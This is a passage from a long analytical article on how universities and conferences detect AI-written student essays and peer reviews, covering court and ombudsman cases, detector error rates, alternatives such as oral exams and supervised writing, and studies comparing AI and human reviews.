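Bodies that hear appeals mostly review how a university reached its decision. New York courts ask whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. In Minnesota, the appeal court asked whether substantial evidence supported the university's finding. The OIA considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision. A student can therefore win or lose an appeal without the reviewing body deciding whether they cheated.

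### Turnitin's advice

Turnitin's advice to universities is much the same as their own rules. Its help page *AI Writing Detection* warns that the model may misidentify both human and AI text, so a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Its product page *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* says that the company does not determine misconduct and only supplies data for teachers, who decide under their institution's policies.

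Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends checking the institution's policy first and then using the score to start a conversation, especially about formative work, which students do for practice and feedback. Turnitin's Josh Johnston also told Times Higher Education that the score is the start of a conversation. He said the company tests its detector to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI-written text as a result.

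This advice is sensible but hard for a teacher to follow. With a take-home essay, the finished text may be the only evidence, and a teacher who has just seen a score of 100% may find it difficult to keep an open mind when meeting the student. What the student says in the meeting can also be used as evidence against them, as one of the OIA's cases shows.

### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

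In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. Newby is autistic and had help from a tutor in the university's support programme for students with such conditions. According to the Nassau County Supreme Court's ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero, met Newby and reported him the same day. Oelze wrote in his report that Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%, and that Newby denied fabricating it with AI but had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. According to Newsday, the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student.

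Newby denied the charge in writing and cited results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. His parents had run the essay through both, and each put the chance that AI had written it at 0%. Thirteen days after the report, Adelphi's academic integrity officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The officer ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or have his registration put on hold.

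The next day, Oelze emailed Newby. The professor had expected the integrity office to examine the file and decide for itself, but it seemed to hold students responsible unless they contested the charge again. Oelze recommended a short reply reminding the officer that Newby disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

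In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. According to the ruling, the professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser that its code of conduct promised to accused students. Adelphi argued that a separate integrity code applied, but the judge found nothing in the code of conduct that excluded integrity cases. The officer had not considered the results from the two other detectors, and an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a real appeal. The judge did not grant Newby's request for reimbursement of tuition fees and costs.

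The email is more ambiguous than the ruling suggests, because Oelze may have been describing what Newby should say rather than withdrawing the charge. The other three reasons don't depend on the email's meaning. The ruling also doesn't settle which detector was right. A 0% score from a free detector is weak evidence of innocence, since a detector that misses AI text would also give 0%. But the officer had one score of 100% and two of 0% for the same essay, and needed to explain why the first deserved more trust.

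### Five complaints to the ombudsman

The OIA has published anonymous summaries of five complaints about AI and misconduct. It chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong. It also says it receives few complaints about AI, perhaps because students who get a light penalty seldom complain.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes the case closest to a confirmed false accusation. An autistic student denied using AI and supplied details of the planning and notes for the essay. The student couldn't attend the panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with others by the student and gave it zero. On appeal, the student pointed out that the detector had also flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted it as the student's own work.

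The OIA was satisfied that the panel had engaged with the essay as well as the detector's report. But it upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's preparation and had relied on comparisons the student had not seen. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The earlier false flag should have made the panel more cautious about the second flag.

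In a second case, from the OIA's 2025 summaries, Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework and the university held a viva. The examiners decided that the student did not understand the work well enough to have written it. The student replied that a long time had passed since submission, and that they had used Grammarly because they believed the rules allowed it for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva, and the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked on the assignment.

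The third case also began with a viva. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had described looking up synonyms on Google, because English was not their first language. The panel had recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The university had not asked for notes or drafts either, although its procedure said it would. The OIA upheld this part of the complaint but accepted a separate finding of collusion, because another person had given more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed.

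In the fourth case, a postgraduate's essay had both a high Turnitin score and references that the university considered invented. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly because there were so many, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student on the module. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown why it found this explanation unconvincing. The case ended when the university offered to reconsider it.

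The university won the fifth case. Examiners had concerns about a student's dissertation, and during the viva the student admitted using AI to help write it. The university required students to declare any AI use on a form, and this student had declared none. A panel gave the dissertation a zero. The student complained that the panel had given no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the decision reasonable. The panel had considered the student's draft notes and replies as well as the admission, and the student already knew the rules from an earlier misconduct case.

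### An expulsion without detector evidence

The University of Minnesota won a more serious case, in which the student never admitted wrongdoing. In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took a written exam that allowed class materials. The instructions barred AI tools "such as ChatGPT, in any part of this exam", according to the State of Minnesota's record of a related complaint, *Haishan Yang vs University of Minnesota*.

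Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that all four members of the grading committee became concerned about Yang's answers. One of them gave the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang sent a 35-page denial. The university let him choose between an informal resolution, under which he would be expelled, and a formal hearing. He chose the hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides presented exhibits and questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously concluded that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him.

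The panel received an AI-probability score over Yang's objection but did not rely on detector evidence. It relied on the graders' judgement that the writing was AI-generated, on irrelevant sources and missing citations, and on what it considered repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

Yang had also received a warning over a homework assignment from a year earlier. According to TechSpot, it contained an instruction to rewrite the text so that it sounded like a foreign student's, "but no ai". Yang said that he had used AI only to check his English.

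Yang lost in two courts. A federal court dismissed one lawsuit in October 2025 because, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. In February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. Yang argued that the university had broken its own procedures by interrupting him, limiting his cross-examination, and providing a link to some AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court said that Yang had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months, and found that he had not shown that the decision-makers were biased. Some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open when Brown reported the ruling.

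Minnesota's procedure was far better than Adelphi's, but the panel trusted experienced graders to recognise AI writing, and nobody had measured how often those graders were wrong. The appeal did not address this weakness. An Open University study suggests that it matters, because training made markers better at detecting AI answers but also led them to flag more honest ones (Mellor, *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*). A panel that sets aside a detector's score because of its error rate should also ask how often the human judgement that replaces it is wrong. In Yang's case, the panel could at least check the sources and citations as well as the style.

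### Nearly 6,000 cases at one university

Internal documents from Australian Catholic University (ACU), which processed flags in bulk, recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The story came from ABC News, where Bergin (2025) wrote that many of the students had done nothing wrong.

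One of them was Madeleine, a nursing student who received an email titled "Academic Integrity Concern" during a final-year placement, while applying for graduate jobs. The investigation took six months, during which the transcript showed "results withheld". NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* reports that students had to explain themselves while the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report of the suspicious passages. This reverses the burden of proof that the OIA describes.

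ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. With 6,000 referrals, that would be 1,500 dismissals. But the share of dismissed cases is not the detector's false positive rate. Some cheats probably escaped for lack of evidence, and some honest students probably failed when they had to prove their innocence. Even 1,500 false flags would fit Turnitin's aim of a rate under 1% if ACU's students had submitted more than 150,000 honest assignments that year. A university can therefore use a detector that meets its maker's target and still put more honest students through misconduct proceedings than it can treat fairly.

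ACU turned Turnitin's AI indicator off on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot, according to its staff notice, *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025).

### Who has switched detection off, and who has kept it

Vanderbilt University, in the United States, disabled Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. According to Do, who runs an education-technology company, Vanderbilt had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year and calculated that a 1% false positive rate implied around 750 wrongly flagged papers. That figure assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers without AI. If AI had written a fifth of them, the figure would be 600, which probably wouldn't have changed the decision. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business doesn't approve detectors because it considers them "highly unreliable".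 Goldbach's company, Mentafy, sells software that focuses on the writing process, so he gains if universities abandon detectors.

The University of Oxford endorses no detector for academic decisions. *The Question of AI Detection*, which Webb-Davies wrote on behalf of the university's AI Competency Centre, explains why. A plagiarism checker finds a matching source that anyone can inspect, whereas an AI detector gives a statistical estimate that nobody can verify on a real student's essay, and a false positive looks the same as a true one. Students can evade detectors with careful prompts or humanisers, so they mostly catch people who use AI badly. AI companies also have far more money to make their models' writing natural than detection companies have to recognise it.

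The first argument is the strongest. It holds even for a detector with an excellent record, because an accused student cannot rebut a score. But Webb-Davies goes too far in writing that no further check can settle the matter. Drafts and notes rarely give certainty, though the standard of proof is only the balance of probability. Such evidence evidently helped to clear the autistic student in the OIA's case.

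Some of Oxford's other evidence is weak. In one demonstration, a detector scored an email written by ChatGPT at only 15%, and at 0% after a few changes, but an email is a poor test of software meant for long prose. In a more worrying example, one of Webb-Davies's colleagues, a neurodivergent non-native speaker, had used ChatGPT for two years to learn academic phrasing. The detector Winston AI scored the colleague's earliest essay at 0% and later ones higher and higher until it flagged one, although the colleague had written them all without AI. This is one person's experience, but many students may be learning to write in the same way.

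Webb-Davies also reports that students in training sessions wonder whether to make a good sentence worse so that it looks human. A detector could have this effect even if it never falsely accused anyone.

Other universities keep detection as one source of evidence. Georgia has made Turnitin its only preferred detector. The University of Melbourne, in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, describes the tool as one of several ways to find out whether a student has used AI inappropriately, and warns staff that formulaic writing can raise the risk of a false positive. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago that the months after the 2023 launch had brought "a lot of panic" and many allegations based only on the score. It said that staff training and new policies in 2025 had helped, but it still doesn't consider the tool reliable enough to be the only basis for a concern.

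The strongest reason for keeping a detector is that teachers will still suspect students after a university switches it off. Jisc (2025), which advises British colleges and universities on technology, writes that opinion has moved decisively away from automated detection, but that many assignments then depend entirely on human detection. Teachers may share the biases of detectors, or have worse ones, and nobody calibrates their judgment. Guidance from JCQ, which represents the British exam boards, still allows schools and colleges to use detection as part of a wider check on whether work is authentic. A detector could even protect a student whom a teacher suspects for no good reason, but only if it rarely misses AI text and the university treats a low score as seriously as a high one.

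### The English regulator's research

In November 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published *Making AI work for students*. The research, done with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, draws on conversations with over 300 staff and students between June and September. It reports that students working unsupervised can often use AI to complete an assessment to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills it is meant to test. It also reports that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student has followed the university's AI policy, and that students often don't know what the policy allows.

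The report also says that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. According to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, the researchers held round tables, workshops and interviews. They did not test any detectors, so this is a judgement about other people's evidence. The claim is right for AI use as a whole, which includes polishing and brainstorming, but it is too sweeping for essays that AI wrote in full, since the best detectors find most of those.

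The OfS concludes that secure assessments, which prevent students from using AI, will often be the most effective. Universities must design assessments that confirm what students know and can do, and guidance on quality regulation published alongside the report assumes that supervised assessments are likely to do this best. In *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) write for the two organisations that they don't want to constrain innovation with heavy-handed intervention. They also report that some students were frustrated that their universities couldn't tell human work from AI work.

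Others want the regulator to go further. In August, the think tank Policy Exchange called for an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026) says the think tank found that four-fifths of institutions rely on assessments that could be highly vulnerable to cheating. McVitty, who edits the higher education site Wonkhe, agrees that relying on detection is a dead end but finds most of the OfS's conclusions obvious. She argues that universities need to know how to change their assessments, and that most have little money and no plan for doing so.

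### The alternatives and what they cost

Four alternatives come up most often: records of the writing process, oral questioning, supervised writing and redesigned tasks.

Goldbach argues that universities should assess the drafts along with the final essay. A student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves a history of confused drafts and reworked arguments, while the history of an essay copied from a chatbot shows a single paste. He calls this history the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. He is right about paraphrasing tools, but a student can fake the history by asking a chatbot for a rough draft and two revisions and typing each into the document on a different day.

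A record of every keystroke is harder to fake. Hao describes how people pause, type in bursts and go back to revise as they write, and how these patterns change or vanish when someone copies out a finished text. The method works best in supervised, computer-based tests, which record keystrokes. An ordinary version history holds less detail and, as with the NeurIPS appeals, students can supply one only if they knew to keep it. Recording every keystroke also puts all students under surveillance to catch some of them.

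Oral questioning directly tests whether students understand what they submitted, but it takes a lot of staff time. If two examiners question each of 200 students for 15 minutes, a single assignment takes 100 hours of staff time. Questioning only the students whom a detector has flagged takes much less time, but then the honest students who face an examiner are the ones the detector wrongly flagged. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the OIA's cases partly support him. One student could not face a panel because of anxiety, and another found that the delay had affected their memory of the work.

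Supervised writing gives the most certainty about who wrote the text. But it tests different skills from a long essay, because students can't research, draft and rethink an argument in three hours. Soon after the OfS published its report, a university provost called a return to in-person exams the worst thing universities could do, because such exams test students' skills poorly (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*, 2026). Universities also need rooms, invigilators and arrangements for disabled students.

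The fourth approach is to change the task so that AI use is either harmless or part of the work. *Crisis to Innovation Learning WITH AI, Not FROM AI* (Stratton-Maher, 2025) describes two first-year nursing cohorts at the University of Southern Queensland, about 420 students in all. Substantiated AI breaches fell from 82 to 8 after the course built AI into its teaching. The figures come from the teacher's entry for an award, and there was no comparison group. They also don't show that students learned more or relied on AI less, because some uses that were breaches under the old rules may have been allowed under the new ones.

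The University of Bath combines supervision with redesign in a "two lane" model, where each assessment must either take place in a closed environment without AI or assume that students will use it. Webb-Davies recommends a similar framework by Danny Liu of the University of Sydney, in which supervised assessments at key points confirm what students have achieved and open ones help them learn along the way.

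Universities have little use for a detector in either lane, because invigilators watch for AI use in the closed lane and it is no longer an offence in the open lane. The drawback is that a degree's credibility then depends largely on the supervised assessments, and universities will have to find other ways to certify the skills that only long, independent work can show.

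## Is AI use the right thing to look for?

AI use is mostly the right thing to look for in student essays, but this is less clear for peer reviews. A teacher learns nothing about a student from an AI-written essay, even if it is better than anything the student could write. But an AI-written review that spots a real error may help a conference chair more than a hurried human review.

### The student's own words

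Students also lose practice when AI writes their essays. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, calls education the most obvious case where it matters who put the words together. She argues that it is very hard to teach people to think if they don't write down their ideas themselves.

This argument also applies to cheating without AI. A student who pays a friend to write an essay gets no practice either, and no AI detector would flag the essay. Teachers look for AI because it is now by far the easiest way for students to hand in work that isn't their own.

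Not every use of AI does this damage. A history teacher who wants to know whether a student can weigh sources may not care whether AI corrected the spelling. One reader replied to Hullman that what matters is whether the student has found the right answers or the critical concepts. But a teacher who has only the finished essay can't tell whether the student or the chatbot found them. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit a ban to the uses that replace the skill being taught, but not to drop the ban entirely.

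### What a conference loses

One reason to police AI use in reviews is confidentiality, but the risk depends on the tool. Elsevier bars reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). ICML's permissive policy allowed uploads to tools that did not train on the data and limited how long they kept it, including models run on the reviewer's own computer. A conference concerned only about leaks could approve certain tools without checking reviews for AI use.

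Accountability is harder to ensure. An author who receives a mistaken criticism needs a person to answer for it. In the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues, 82.6% of the reviewers who had used AI said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About one in six did not say this, and some of those who did may well have been overstating, even though the survey was anonymous.

The organisers also chose the reviewer for expert judgement, and they could get a chatbot's opinion themselves for less than a dollar. If a reviewer secretly submits one, the organisers may mistake it for an independent expert view. Chatbots are also not very independent of one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 21.0% between the criticisms of two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. An area chair who sees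 the same objection in two reviews may therefore take it as confirmation when both reviews came from similar models.

### AI reviews against paid experts

All of this would matter less if AI reviews were better than human ones. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that they are, even when the human reviewers are at their best.

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid well, read the whole draft and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality high or very high. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review all 124 eligible manuscripts, which had 134 human reviews in total, under two conditions.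 In one, the model received the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions for human reviewers. In the other, it received a custom prompt and could search the web.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews of each manuscript. It ranked them overall and on whichever of seven topics applied, such as methods, framing and sources, and scored them from 0 to 10. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the reviews reversed, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

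The judge preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and in the other two the choice changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, each compared ten pairs. They preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 comparisons. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). They found no invented sources in the AI reviews.

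Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead after King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in AI style, and also when they compared only reviews of similar length. This suggests that the AI judge wasn't just favouring AI prose or longer reviews. The editors' verdict is separate evidence, although it rests on only 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the true share favouring the AI reviews could be as low as about 70%, which would still be a clear preference.

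According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could therefore judge whether a review looked useful, but not whether it was right. The check of claims fills part of this gap, but it counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. A review could ask for a pointless experiment or miss a fatal flaw without adding to its error count.

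Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other researchers' complaints that the sample contained little qualitative work, that the editors may not have known the manuscripts' fields, and that a language model generated the topics for comparison. The last complaint doesn't affect the overall ranking, which the judge made from the two reviews alone. The other two are reasons not to assume the same result in, say, history or law. King and Worthington, who helped create and run rapidPeer, agree that they would need more evidence to extend their findings beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences.

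### Better advice and better decisions

The experiment's most important limit is that RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise the paper and not to focus on whether it suits a particular journal. The experiment therefore shows that AI can give authors better-looking advice, but not whether it would make better decisions about what to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice improved the papers. Turner concludes that AI could take over more of the work of improving papers, but that an accountable person should decide whether a field ought to read them.

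An experiment described in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives some reason to doubt AI verdicts. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on language processing. Four models accepted nearly all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. These models are older than the one King and Worthington used, and the comparison with the conference's acceptance rate is fair only if the 137 papers were typical submissions. Even so, verdicts that accept nearly every paper don't help an editor choose among them.

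Specialists who judged individual criticisms gave a more mixed verdict than the former editors did. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had raised.

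The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine, so minor remarks may have lowered the human average. The scientists also identified 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, including a poor grasp of what is normal in a subfield and a tendency to overstate small problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for, human reviewers". The models were a generation older than Claude Opus 4.8, so the gap in correctness may have closed.

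Length also makes AI reviews look more thorough than they are. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. The AI reviews covered more of the points that human reviewers made, but adjusting for length removed most of this advantage.

### Labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried using AI as an official reviewer for its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in under 24 hours. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised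 and revised its own draft. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which left the decisions to people.

The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, about a third of them on AI reviews. The AI reviews had higher average ratings on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse on the other three because they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own, and made slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

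Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer, so enthusiasts and opponents may both have been overrepresented. Their answers still suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

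The way a conference uses AI also matters. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers. Their full system caught 64% of the errors, while a single prompt for the same task caught 43%. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot is closer to using the single prompt.

When a conference provides official AI reviews, secret ones duplicate what it already offers. This gives organisers another reason to object to secret reviews and makes them harder to excuse as extra help for authors. Of the 1,457 people who answered the ICML survey's question about a trial of labelled AI reviews, 53.9% supported one in some form and 29.9% opposed one. Some AAAI respondents objected on principle, and others feared that authors would write to please the AI or that people would forget how to review. Reviewing is also practice, especially for doctoral students, so the argument for policing essays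 to make sure students get practice applies to reviews too.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Hullman offers a way to make such disagreements explicit. Her example is about papers submitted to a conference, but it applies to any text that people read for its content. She imagines three types of author.

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- Type B authors leave much of both the thinking and the writing to AI.
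- Type C authors have their own ideas and get AI to write them up.

Suppose the conference wants to reject only type B. If the detector almost never flags type A and almost always flags the other two, then

P(type B | flagged) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C)

where p_B and p_C are the shares of authors of each type. The organisers should reject a flagged paper if this probability exceeds c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of letting an unacceptable one through. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad, the cut-off is 67%, and if it is three times as bad, 75%. The first two rows of the table use Hullman's proportions, and the last is an added example.

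| Type A | Type B | Type C | Chance that a flagged paper is type B | Reject if twice as bad? | Reject if three times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 67% | Borderline | No |
| 35% | 40% | 25% | 62% | No | No |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 83% | Yes | Yes |

The formula no longer includes the detector's accuracy. Even with a perfect detector of AI text, the organisers in the first row would have a one in three chance of rejecting someone whose ideas were their own.

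When students must write an essay themselves, types B and C both break the rule. With the proportions in the first row and Pangram's own false positive rate of one in 10,000, a flagged essay would have a more than 99.99% chance of breaking the rule, as long as nobody of type A had used AI to polish. The same flag can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence of rule-breaking in an essay but close to useless for a paper or a review.

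Hullman leaves out people who take their ideas from AI and write the text themselves, because she thinks they are rare. But they may be common among reviewers. In the ICML survey, 24.2% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using AI to brainstorm feedback or questions. The policy forbade this, and a detector could easily miss it.

She stresses that her proportions are guesses, and that filtering by detector also changes what authors do. They may spend effort removing dashes and stock phrases that have nothing to do with the research. She still thinks the flood of questionable AI papers currently does science more harm than discouraging AI writing would.

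### Disclosure, responsibility and refusal

Instead of banning AI, some journals ask reviewers to disclose their use of it. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve a report's language or search the literature if they disclose it. Disclosure helps an editor interpret a report, but only if reviewers are honest. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 employees in which over half admitted concealing their use of AI at work. Reviewers also have a reason to conceal their use if they expect disclosure to count against them.

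Another option is to hold reviewers responsible for what they submit, however they produced it. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft a report with AI if they check its facts and remain accountable for it. Under both of ICML's policies, a reviewer could be disciplined for an invented reference, even where AI use was allowed. Many respondents to ICML's survey wanted enforcement to focus on this kind of responsibility, and some said that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others replied that any permitted use would grow until people had AI write the whole review.

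A responsibility rule doesn't require a detector and also covers careless human reviews. But someone has to judge the reviews' quality, and length can sway that judgement. At ICML, reviews 1,000 characters longer tended to get higher ratings from area chairs. The rule also allows a competent review that contains no human judgement, which is acceptable only if the editor wants sound criticisms from any source.

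Journals could instead run the AI themselves. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes a system in which reviewers receive the manuscript, an AI assessment and the author's reply to it, which would reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools in private. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter about any points they dispute. Kostakos's *Ignore the Writing* (2026) proposes that machines verify the experimental record while people judge only whether the work is worth pursuing. Under all these schemes, authors may learn to satisfy the machine. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that even a tool that only reports which checks a paper has passed will encourage more papers designed to pass them.

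Some reviewers question whether they should review AI-written papers at all. Hullman and Auyon Siddiq of UCLA maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, whose supporters decline to review a paper if its prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers normally assume the authors chose each claim deliberately and are ready to defend it, and that AI prose weakens this assumption. Expert attention is scarce, so reviewers may save it for papers where they have less doubt about this.

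The commitment acknowledges that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and it does not ask editors to reject anything on that basis. It also doesn't allow reviewers to breach confidentiality by sending a manuscript to an outside detector, so many will have to judge the prose themselves. A mistaken refusal harms an author much less than a mistaken desk rejection, because the editor can invite someone else. If many reviewers joined, however, authors who had written up their own ideas with AI could wait much longer for a review. Hullman and Siddiq don't regard refusal as a lasting solution. They want journals and conferences to establish that authors stand behind a paper before sending it out for review, so that reviewers no longer have to guess from the prose.
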